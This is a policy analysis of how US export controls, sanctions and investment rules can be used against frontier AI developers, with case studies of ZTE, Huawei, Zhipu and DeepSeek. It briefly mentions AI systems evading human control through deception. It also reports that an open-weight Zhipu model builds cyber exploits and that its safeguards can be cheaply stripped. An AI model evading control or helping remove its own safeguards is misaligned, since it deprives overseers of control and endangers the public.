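# Using sanctions, export controls and investment rules to govern frontier AI developers

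## The powers, the agencies that hold them and the points where they touch an AI developer

Sanctions, export controls and investment rules are legal powers that let a government restrict trade, payments and investment for reasons of national security or foreign policy. In the United States, the Treasury and Commerce departments run most of them. Officials can freeze a company's property, forbid others to supply it or stop Americans from investing in it, usually without going to court first. Congress and successive presidents built these powers to use against hostile states, arms dealers and foreign technology firms. Since 2025, the government has threatened or used them against frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) and their foreign customers.

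The United States has little law written for frontier AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary government review of new models before release. The review lasts up to 30 days, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) concluded that oversight increasingly relied on existing legal authorities and informal coordination. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the US developer Anthropic.

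### Three offices and their statutes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls. It decides which goods, software and technology need a licence, for which destinations and recipients, and grants or refuses those licences. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

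The EAR cover more than physical shipments leaving the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), from the law firm Steptoe, explains that US jurisdiction attaches to the item and travels with it, so a chip resold from one foreign country to another can still need a US licence. Under the foreign direct product rule, so can some goods made entirely abroad with US technology or equipment. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own building, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country. The rules generally do not cover published information, such as data on a public website.

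ECRA also lets BIS issue rules without the proposal and comment period that most federal agencies must go through, so it can put a new control into force on the day of publication.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs financial sanctions, most of which rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The U.S. Supreme Court summarized how the statute works in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs. The President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the country and declare a national emergency. The President may then regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The Court held that these powers do not include tariffs. It described the actions the statute does allow as ways of sanctioning foreign actors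 or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce.

Presidents have had little difficulty meeting the emergency condition. They had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA by January 2024, 39 of which were still in effect, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service study (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024). Early emergencies targeted foreign states and their governments, while later ones also targeted terrorists, people behind cyber attacks and certain persons associated with the International Criminal Court. So there is precedent for applying the statute in new fields, though nearly always against foreign parties.

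The Treasury's Office of Investment Security handles investment into and out of the United States. For inbound investment, it supports the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of stakes in American companies and can impose conditions on them or recommend that the President block them. The Treasury sought ideas for streamlining its reviews in the *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

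The office also runs a newer programme covering outbound investment. President Biden started it in August 2023 with an executive order under IEEPA, and the Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025, as HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 Congress put the programme into statute through the COINS Act, in a new Title VIII of the Defense Production Act, so a later president can no longer end it simply by revoking an order. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write new regulations, and the old ones stay in force until then, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*.

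Formally, BIS handles goods and know-how, OFAC handles property and payments, and the investment office handles capital, but other agencies also shape BIS's decisions. A committee drawn from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides whom BIS puts on its main blacklist. When BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips in November, it said the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A developer may therefore have to look beyond BIS to learn who is making export policy.

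### The main instruments

That blacklist is the Entity List. Anyone who wants to supply a listed company with the items named in its entry needs a licence, which BIS often refuses. BIS's *Entity List* dates the first version to February 1997, when its purpose was to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since grown to cover any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Under the current regulation, BIS needs only a reasonable belief, not proof, that a company is involved in such activity or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Some entries require a licence for everything under US export jurisdiction, including ordinary goods that could otherwise go to the same country without one, while others cover a narrower set of items.

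A denial order is harsher. It bars a named person from taking part in any export of items subject to the EAR, and bars others from supplying that person with them. BIS mostly uses it to punish or stop breaches of export law. Unlike the Entity List, which covers foreign persons, a denial order can name an American company.

BIS can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it privately, without a published rule, that it now needs a licence for a stated export. The regulations let BIS require a licence for dealings with a particular entity either by adding the entity to the public list or by notifying a single exporter. BIS sent such letters to the chip designer Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China. HSF Kramer warns that heavier use of them makes the law more volatile, since BIS can impose or remove a requirement at short notice.

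Blocking, OFAC's strongest measure, freezes all property of a designated person that is in the United States or held by a US person, and bars US persons from dealing with the target. OFAC explains that the owner keeps legal title but cannot sell, spend or move anything without permission. Blocking also extends to any company owned 50 percent or more by blocked persons, whether or not OFAC has named it. BIS issued a similar ownership rule for the Entity List in September 2025, then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a company's Entity List listing may not cover its subsidiaries.

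The outbound investment rule bans some US investments in foreign technology companies and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. It currently covers companies with ties to China, Hong Kong or Macau that work on AI, quantum computing or semiconductors, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026). Once the Treasury writes the new regulations, the programme will also cover Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while the Maduro regime lasts, Venezuela, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

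### What a developer depends on

A frontier developer needs capital, chips, staff, customers and a way to send and receive payments. Each need exposes it to a different mix of powers.

| Need | Powers that reach it | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Outbound rule (US money into a Chinese developer); CFIUS review (foreign money into a US developer); blocking | Investment Security; OFAC |
| Chips | Export licences, Entity List, denial orders, foreign direct product rule | BIS |
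| Staff | Deemed export rule (foreign nationals in the US); blocking (US persons working for the target) | BIS; OFAC |
| Customers | Licence requirements for foreign users, including by is-informed letter; blocking (US users of the target's products) | BIS; OFAC |
| Payment channels | Blocking | OFAC |

Blocking appears in most rows because it applies to people. US citizens and permanent residents must comply wherever they live, as must everyone in the United States and every US-incorporated company, including its foreign branches. A blocked developer would therefore lose American banks, investors, cloud providers and app stores together. Foreign firms also have reason to avoid the developer, because the rules forbid them to cause a US person to commit a violation. OFAC can soften the effect by issuing general licences, which anybody may use, or specific licences for a single applicant.

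Export controls attach to items, so their effect depends on whether a controlled item changes hands. The Entity List can stop a listed company from buying a server, but it does not freeze the company's bank account or stop an American from downloading its app. Chips have therefore been the main target of these controls, and BIS keeps loosening and tightening the rules on them. In January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) introduced case-by-case licence review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to Chinese buyers. In November the bureau tightened the rules on renting chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

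### US developers, foreign developers and foreign customers

Public argument about "sanctioning AI companies" tends to run together three targets whose legal positions differ a great deal.

Foreign developers, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, are the kind of target the drafters had in mind. BIS can list them, OFAC can block them if an emergency order covers their conduct, and the Treasury can stop American investors from funding them.

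A foreign customer is a person or company outside the United States, or a foreign national inside it, who uses a US developer's models or rents US-made chips. Export law restricts where an item may go, so a customer who has done nothing wrong may still lose access. A hospital in Toronto, for example, may lose a tool because of what others could do with it.

Short of a denial order, these powers mostly reach a US developer through its users abroad, its staff from other countries and its overseas investors. The Entity List names foreign persons, and the outbound rule covers US investment in foreign companies. IEEPA requires a threat from abroad and property in which a foreigner has an interest. A large AI company with overseas shareholders and customers holds plenty of property that might qualify, but purely domestic business does not meet the condition. Export controls have a similar limit,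 because a San Francisco developer exports nothing when it buys chips for a data centre in Texas, hires American engineers and sells to American firms.

An order can therefore impose a loss on someone other than its recipient. The Commerce Department sent its June 2026 order to Anthropic, a US developer, but the order barred foreign customers.

### Denial and leverage

A measure can work by denial, which means taking away the target's means to act. A developer that cannot get advanced chips will struggle to train its next model, whatever its managers want. Denial does not require the target's cooperation or a clear demand, but the item withheld must be hard to replace. It weakens when the target finds another supplier, learns to make the item domestically or gets by with less.

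Leverage works by giving a company's managers a reason to change its conduct, so that officials will lift the measure. The company has to know what the government wants, be able to do it, and believe that relief will follow. The law allows such bargains. BIS may remove an entity that has stopped the offending activity and is unlikely to resume it, and any listed company may apply in writing to have its entry removed or changed. OFAC also considers removal requests. A threat alone may be enough to change a company's conduct, and the threat of blocking sanctions against Moonshot can be read this way.

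The same instrument can be used to change a company's behaviour or to deny it supplies. The Chinese telecoms equipment maker ZTE changed its management to win back its American supplies, while its rival Huawei stayed on the Entity List and set about replacing them. The two purposes conflict. Denial works best when the target expects no relief and cannot prepare, but a company that expects no relief has no reason to change its behaviour and a strong reason to build substitutes. Casey and colleagues found that emergencies under IEEPA often last nearly a decade. A single company's designation can end much sooner, but a board deciding whether to comply may well doubt that it will.

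### Preventing catastrophe and keeping a lead

A policy has a catastrophic-risk aim if it is meant to prevent mass harm from AI, whether through misuse, such as a biological or cyber attack, or through systems that escape human control. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, came close to this definition. It singled out models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. Steptoe reproduces the order's three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber attacks through automated discovery of vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception. A model could qualify even if its developer had fitted safeguards against those uses, and the dangers described did not depend on where the developer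 was based.

Much of the official case for AI export controls rests on a different aim, keeping a lead over China. When the Trump administration rescinded its predecessor's global chip rule in May 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised to share American AI with trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* summarises a similar argument from the rule's supporters, that strict controls protected America's advantage in computing power and kept adversaries from developing advanced models for national security uses.

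The United States' lead over China grows when the United States speeds up or China slows down, and it can grow while both countries' models become more dangerous. Catastrophic risk depends on what the models can do, who can get access to them and how well anyone controls them. If an American company releases a model that gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, the release may look like a success measured by the lead, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe would want it stopped regardless of the company's nationality. If a chip ban sets a Chinese developer back by six months and the developer skips safety tests to make up time, the ban may increase the risk even as it widens the lead.

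The two aims often coincide. Someone who cares only about keeping the lead and someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe would both want to stop a hostile army from stealing a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model. Official documents usually put both aims under "national security", which makes the motive for a given measure hard to identify. It helps to ask whether officials would still want the measure if the dangerous model were American, and whether they would if China had no AI industry.

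## Cutting a company off from its suppliers: ZTE and Huawei

ZTE and Huawei are China's two largest makers of telecoms network equipment. BIS cut ZTE off from American supplies in April 2018 and Huawei in May 2019. Both cases began with alleged breaches of the US embargo on Iran. ZTE stopped work within weeks, accepted the government's terms and regained its supplies after 89 days. Huawei has been on the Entity List for more than seven years. In that time it lost most of its phone business, rebuilt part of it with chips made in China and became the country's leading designer of AI chips.

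### How a cut-off works

A denial order binds both the buyer and the seller. Under BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order*, ZTE could not apply for a licence to buy items subject to the EAR, and nobody could help finance such a purchase. Nor could anyone install, repair or test American equipment that ZTE already owned. A technician could not fix a German machine in a ZTE factory if the job needed an American spare part. The ban covered even off-the-shelf components and commercial software, according to the law firm alert *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018).

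Suppliers can still apply for a licence to export to a company on the Entity List. Most of the exceptions that often let exporters ship without a licence no longer apply, and BIS decides each application under the review policy stated in the company's entry. For Huawei that policy was a presumption of denial, so suppliers had to expect a refusal.

Neither instrument can stop the sale of an item that is outside US jurisdiction. A product made abroad normally falls under the EAR only if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of it. In 2019 a chip made to Huawei's design in a Taiwanese factory could stay below that share, even though the factory used American machines and Huawei's engineers had used American design software.

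The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by making jurisdiction depend on how an item was made. In the version that BIS wrote for Huawei, a foreign chipmaker has two things to establish:

- Is the chip the direct product of specified US technology or software, or does it come from a plant whose essential equipment is?
- Does the chipmaker know that the chip is for Huawei?

If both answers are yes, the chipmaker needs a US licence to send the chip from Taiwan to Shenzhen. BIS reads the terms broadly. "Essential" equipment covers machines used at any stage of production, including testing, and "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a chipmaker cannot protect itself by not asking. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, the rule gave BIS a say over most of the world's advanced chip supply.

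### ZTE: 89 days

In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations of US export rules. It had conspired for years to build telecoms networks in Iran with American equipment, and it had shipped equipment to North Korea. It had also obstructed the investigation. In early 2016 it set up a team of employees to destroy or sanitise records of its Iranian business and hide them from its own outside lawyers. Each member signed a secrecy agreement that set a penalty of 1 million yuan, about $150,000, for breaking it.

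ZTE settled with BIS, the Treasury and the Justice Department for a combined $1.19 billion. BIS suspended a seven-year denial order and $300 million of that sum on condition that ZTE commit no new violations and answer questions truthfully.

ZTE broke the second condition by falsely telling the government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the scheme. BIS asked for details in February 2018. About a month later, ZTE sent the promised letters of reprimand and admitted that its earlier statements were false. All but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses. ZTE asked why it would risk a denial order that "would effectively destroy the Company" merely to avoid sending letters and cutting bonuses. BIS answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation. The company had already paid $892 million without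 reforming, and BIS doubted that another $300 million would change it. On 15 April 2018, BIS activated the denial order, to run until March 2025.

For a year, ZTE had faced a threat that it described as fatal, yet it still wrote dishonest letters about staff bonuses. Perhaps its managers did not believe that BIS would carry out the threat. The order itself worked far faster. ZTE announced in early May that its major operating activities had ceased, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

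American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. That share understates ZTE's dependence, because the company could not sell phones with parts missing. Its smartphones used processors from the US company Qualcomm, and ZTE could not redesign them around another supplier's chip in a few weeks. The order also took effect on the day BIS issued it, which left ZTE no time to stockpile parts.

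On 13 May, four weeks after the order, President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working on a way to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," Trump wrote, adding that the Commerce Department had been instructed to get it done. According to Thompson Hine, the president acted against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials.

Under the terms set in June, ZTE had to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, and replace its entire board and senior leadership (Thompson Hine). It also had to retain a compliance coordinator chosen by BIS for ten years and submit nine audit reports (JD Supra). The Commerce Department lifted the order shortly after ZTE deposited the escrow money in July (Commerce Department 2018). BIS kept a new ten-year denial order in reserve, which it can activate if ZTE breaks the terms during a ten-year probation (BIS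 2018).

BIS had imposed the order because ZTE lied to investigators. The president intervened while the United States and China were negotiating over trade, and the reason he gave for relief was employment in China, which had nothing to do with whether ZTE could now be trusted. Other companies could reasonably infer that compliance was only one route to relief, since their own governments might bargain a US penalty away. The episode also showed Chinese leaders that the United States could shut down a major Chinese company in weeks, which gave them a strong reason to reduce that exposure.

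But the president's intervention made the offer of relief believable. ZTE's shareholders could replace the board knowing that he wanted a deal. Senators tried and failed to reinstate the penalties through the annual defence bill, which shows that even a president's promise was not wholly secure.

ZTE has stayed in business and moved into AI hardware. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 116.8 billion yuan, up 16 percent on a year earlier, and 38 percent of that revenue came from servers, data-centre equipment and other computing products, according to Wang Jing (2026), in *从通信设备到AI算力* ("From telecoms equipment to AI computing power"). ZTE now sells cabinets that each hold 128 AI processors.

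### Huawei: the listing and the gap in it

Federal prosecutors had indicted Huawei on 13 counts, including causing the export of American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence. BIS relied on that indictment when it listed the company on 16 May 2019. Its notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), also covered 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 countries and territories, on the ground that Huawei would otherwise use them to get round the listing. BIS added another 46 affiliates that August.

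Within days of the first listing, BIS issued a temporary general licence that let companies keep existing Huawei networks running and support phones that people already owned. BIS wanted to protect Huawei's customers while they found other equipment, and it extended the licence several times before letting it lapse in August 2020. By some estimates, as many as a quarter of rural American carriers had Huawei equipment, and Congress had authorised $1 billion to help such carriers replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE. When the licence ended, BIS made its exemption for cybersecurity research and vulnerability disclosure permanent, after commenters warned that unpatched Huawei devices would endanger everyone connected to them.

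The listing did limited damage to Huawei's sales in its first year. Huawei shipped 240.6 million phones in 2019, more than Apple, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%*. Its revenue reached a record 891 billion yuan in 2020, according to KrASIA (2026). Unlike ZTE, Huawei designed its own phone processors, called Kirin, and had them made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. The Entity List restrictions largely did not apply to the chips TSMC made for Huawei.

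In May 2020, BIS targeted that supply with a Federal Register rule, *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), which applied the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed. Factories could still finish chips they had begun before 15 May if they shipped them before midnight on 14 September, which gave Huawei four months to take delivery.

Industry commenters pointed out that Huawei could get around the May rule by buying another company's chips from the same factories instead of ordering its own designs. BIS removed the design condition on 17 August in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The rule then covered any chip made with the specified US technology or equipment if it was going into a Huawei product or if Huawei was a party to the sale. BIS also listed 38 more affiliates, many of them in cloud computing. It relaxed the policy in one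 respect, agreeing to consider licences case by case for foreign-made items that could support only telecoms equipment below the 5G level.

One commenter asked BIS to license US sales of non-sensitive items that Huawei could easily buy elsewhere, arguing that refusing them would only send the business to foreign competitors. BIS declined and put the foreign-made goods under the same presumption of denial, so that American and foreign sellers would both lose the business.

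### What happened to Huawei's sales

The effect was almost immediate. In the last quarter of 2020, the first full quarter after the September deadline, Huawei's global phone shipments fell 43 percent from a year earlier to 32 million, according to The Express Tribune's *Huawei smartphone shipments plummet amid US sanctions* (2021). Huawei shipped 188.5 million phones in 2020, and shipments fell by more than 81 percent in 2021. Part of the 2021 fall arose because the 2020 figure included Honor, a brand that Huawei sold that November. The quarterly figures are better evidence. Canalys' *China smartphone market declines 11% in 2020* (2021), which counted Honor in both 2019 and 2020, puts Huawei's fourth-quarter shipments in China at 33.3 million in 2019 and 18.8 million in 2020.

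Most of those lost sales went to other Chinese companies. Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi together sold about 10 million more phones in China that quarter than a year before, while Apple sold 2.6 million more. The three Chinese brands could still buy American chips, so US component makers probably recovered some of the sales they had lost at Huawei by selling to its rivals.

Huawei's total revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent* (2026). That implies revenue of about 630 billion yuan for the year. Again, the sale of Honor explains some of the decline. The company survived because it also sold network equipment, had a large home market and could afford heavy spending on research.

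In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a Kirin processor made in China by SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. Huawei has since shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). That is a real recovery, but the three-year total is less than half the number of phones Huawei sold in 2019 alone. Huawei is still gaining in China, where its smartphone shipments grew while the overall market shrank, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China's smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026).

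Huawei (2026) reported revenue of 880.9 billion yuan (about $126 billion) and a net profit of 68 billion yuan for 2025. Revenue was still slightly below its 2020 record, even before adjusting for inflation. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose 9.6 percent to 467.8 billion yuan, but profit fell 36 percent to 23.8 billion. Research and development spending rose to 25.9 percent of revenue, from 21.8 percent in 2025. BNN Bloomberg attributes the lower profit to higher component prices and to research spending, which includes the cost of replacing foreign technology.

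### AI chips, and how much of the substitution is Chinese

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates output by counting chips and converting them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip first shipped in 2022.

| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
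| Computing power of 2026 output, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output in 2026 is thus less than 4 percent of Nvidia's by computing power. Demand for Huawei's chips far exceeds what the company can make. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight component supply. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips to run its models, but leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia hardware for training.

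Much of the output so far has depended on foreign parts that the controls were supposed to stop. SemiAnalysis, a chip analysis firm, estimated that Huawei had got around the export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) made by TSMC, according to The Decoder. Huawei's leading 2025 chip contained TSMC silicon and South Korean memory, according to a teardown reported by Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that even in 2026, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, while half of the total use a slower kind that Chinese factories can make in quantity.

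Even so, Chinese chipmaking is expanding. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck. The scarce part is now high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made stacks.

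The Entity List caused only part of these shortages. Huawei's listing and the 2020 rules cut it off from TSMC, but the limits on memory and chipmaking machines come largely from later controls on China as a whole. Sanctions also explain only part of the substitution, since Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry before 2019. The cut-off gave Huawei, a rich company with strong engineers, a commercial reason to pay for one.

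### Conditions for success

ZTE and Huawei differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference decided the outcome. Still, the cases suggest five conditions that make a cut-off more likely to work: an input the target cannot replace, few alternative suppliers, cooperation from allies, a clear demand and a credible promise of relief. The last two matter mainly when the cut-off is used as leverage, since denying a company supplies does not require its cooperation.

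ZTE depended on American components for phones already in production, and losing any important one was enough to halt a product line. Huawei's critical input in 2019 was TSMC's manufacturing, and the cut-off began to hurt Huawei only when BIS found a way to control that input. In phones, this gave the United States an advantage for about three years, until SMIC could make a usable processor. In AI chips, high-bandwidth memory has become the harder input to replace. Whether a company can replace an input depends on how much time it has. ZTE might have found substitutes for Qualcomm's processors in three years, but it could stay in business for only a few weeks without them.

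A cut-off is easier to enforce when there are few suppliers, because officials have fewer companies to watch. Huawei's case is a better test of this than ZTE's, since ZTE had no time to look for other suppliers. Very few factories could make Huawei's best processors, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the latest AI memory that Chinese chipmakers can no longer buy. Huawei still accumulated millions of TSMC dies, which suggests that officials also need to know who a supplier's customers are buying for.

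The United States needed little help from allies against ZTE because withholding American parts was enough. Against Huawei it first used the foreign direct product rule, which put foreign companies under US licensing whether or not their governments agreed. The companies had reason to obey because they could not run their factories without American equipment. The United States needed more cooperation from allies to hold back Huawei's replacement suppliers, such as SMIC. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC at an older generation of manufacturing, known as 7 nanometres. An American ban would have held SMIC back much less if the Dutch and Japanese makers of that equipment had been free to fill the gap.

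The US made much clearer demands of ZTE than of Huawei. ZTE had to pay a penalty, change its leadership and admit monitors. It could do all of this within weeks, and BIS could check that it had. The notice that listed Huawei described past conduct and a continuing risk, but set no steps that would end the listing. Even if Huawei had settled the Iran charges and changed its management, the US would still have objected to a Chinese company supplying the world's telecoms networks. The listing was therefore poorly suited to changing Huawei's conduct, but it and the rules that followed greatly limited Huawei's access to advanced chips for several years.

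The promise of relief was strongest for ZTE, and the Commerce Department lifted its order soon after the company made its last payment. Huawei had much less reason to expect relief. The committee that runs the Entity List can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so any single department can keep a company on the list. BIS also tightened the restrictions on Huawei three times in the fifteen months after first listing it, which made investing in substitutes look safer than waiting.

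ZTE's deal with BIS covered only export privileges, so other agencies could still act against the company. In November 2019 the Federal Communications Commission barred carriers from using a federal telecoms subsidy to buy equipment from ZTE or Huawei, and in June 2020 it formally named both companies as threats to national security. ZTE lost American customers even though it had complied with BIS and regained its suppliers.

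## Blacklisting foreign AI developers: Zhipu, DeepSeek and a list that stopped growing

Unlike ZTE and Huawei, which needed a steady flow of physical parts, an AI developer needs computing power, engineers, data and money, and it can deliver its product as a file. BIS put the Chinese AI developer Zhipu (now also called Z.AI) on the Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu went on to release some of the world's strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. BIS later stopped adding names to the list for about thirteen months, although a government committee had approved more than 100 new ones, including DeepSeek.

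### What a listing takes from a company that makes models

A listing restricts what others may supply to a company, so its effect depends on what the company would otherwise have imported. Advanced AI chips are a Chinese developer's most valuable import, and exporters already needed a licence to send the best ones to any buyer in China. Zhipu's listing therefore mainly restricted its access to less valuable goods, such as ordinary servers, network equipment, commercial software and weaker chips. Its disadvantage probably grew when case-by-case review of H200 sales began in January 2026, because exporters may now get a licence to supply unlisted developers, while applications to supply Zhipu still face a presumption of denial.

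Developers can also get computing power without importing chips, by renting them in someone else's data centre. BIS left such rentals largely unrestricted until its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

A listing also doesn't stop the developer from distributing its models. Zhipu is the supplier when it publishes a model's weights, so an American firm can download the model and run it on its own servers. Many American firms use Chinese models this way because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones, according to a joint investigation by two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Zhipu's engineers can still read published American research, and investors can still buy the company's shares unless another rule forbids it.

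### Zhipu since January 2025

BIS listed ten Zhipu companies on 16 January 2025. The one-sentence reason in its notice, Federal Register (2025), was that they advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. The regulation requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing, but BIS does not have to publish them, and it named no military project or customer. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

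Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a post that translates the company's statement, also reported that BIS had given Zhipu a "Footnote 4" designation. This designation extends a listing to certain foreign-made goods through a foreign direct product rule, similar to the one BIS applied to Huawei in 2020. But the published entries do not include the designation, so Zhipu's listing covers foreign-made goods only if some other rule brings them under US jurisdiction.

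BIS's stated grounds for listing Zhipu did not concern the safety of its models. In May 2024 Zhipu had become the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that 16 developers made at a summit in Seoul. BIS set no safety condition that Zhipu could meet to leave the list, so the listing gave the company no new reason to keep those promises.

Zhipu said the listing would have no material effect, because the company had its own technology for every stage of building a model. But MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that it would damage business confidence and work with foreign partners.

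Zhipu's models have improved quickly since then. In June 2026 its GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark, according to *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026). Two months later the company released GLM-5.3-Flash with open weights. It matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a composite index of benchmarks at about a fortieth of the price, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site China.org.cn. Developers, including foreign users, had already sent more than 60 trillion tokens (word fragments that models process) through an anonymous test version on two international platforms.

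Zhipu ran GLM-5.3-Flash on 100,000 Chinese chips. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) adds that the company used Chinese chips for every request during the test. Both statements are about running a finished model, which is easier on weaker hardware than training one.

The company has not caught up with the American leaders everywhere. It released GLM-5.4 in November through a subscription service for programmers, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). In *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) ("After nearly 100 days, the three-trillion-parameter Chinese AI giant has still not arrived"), the Chinese technology site 快科技 said it did not expect that model to beat the top American ones, and blamed shortages of money and computing power across the Chinese industry.

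The controls on chip exports to China as a whole explain most of Zhipu's shortage of chips and its turn to Chinese ones, since unlisted rivals show the same pattern. DeepSeek is also installing Huawei processors in large numbers. The founder of MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that BIS has not listed, named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on its newest model (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). The listing probably made buying equipment slower and more expensive for Zhipu and gave it another reason to choose Chinese suppliers, but nobody has measured that extra effect.

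Zhipu's funding is even weaker evidence, because the Entity List does not restrict investment. Its success in raising money shows only that being put on the list did not deter investors. Its investors had included Alibaba and Tencent before it was blacklisted, according to BusinessWorld, and it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The House committees found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power were sustaining China's leading developers through heavy losses.

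By September 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, had identified Zhipu's newest open-weight model as the most capable yet released for cyber operations. An American developer reported that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the House Homeland Security Committee report, anyone can strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This is the most important fact about Zhipu for catastrophic risk, and the listing does not change it. BIS can make the next model harder to train, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

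### DeepSeek and the names held back

In 2025 the interagency committee that runs the Entity List approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but Commerce did not publish the names. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported this in June 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. They said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not explain the delay to Reuters, but said it used many tools every day against "bad actors".

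Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, points out that a committee vote normally leads to a listing. But a listing has legal force only once BIS publishes it. Although Commerce has one of the committee's four or five votes, it can in practice overrule the other members by leaving a decision unpublished.

US officials made more specific allegations against DeepSeek than BIS published against Zhipu. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported Chinese military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Anthropic and OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training its models on the outputs of theirs.

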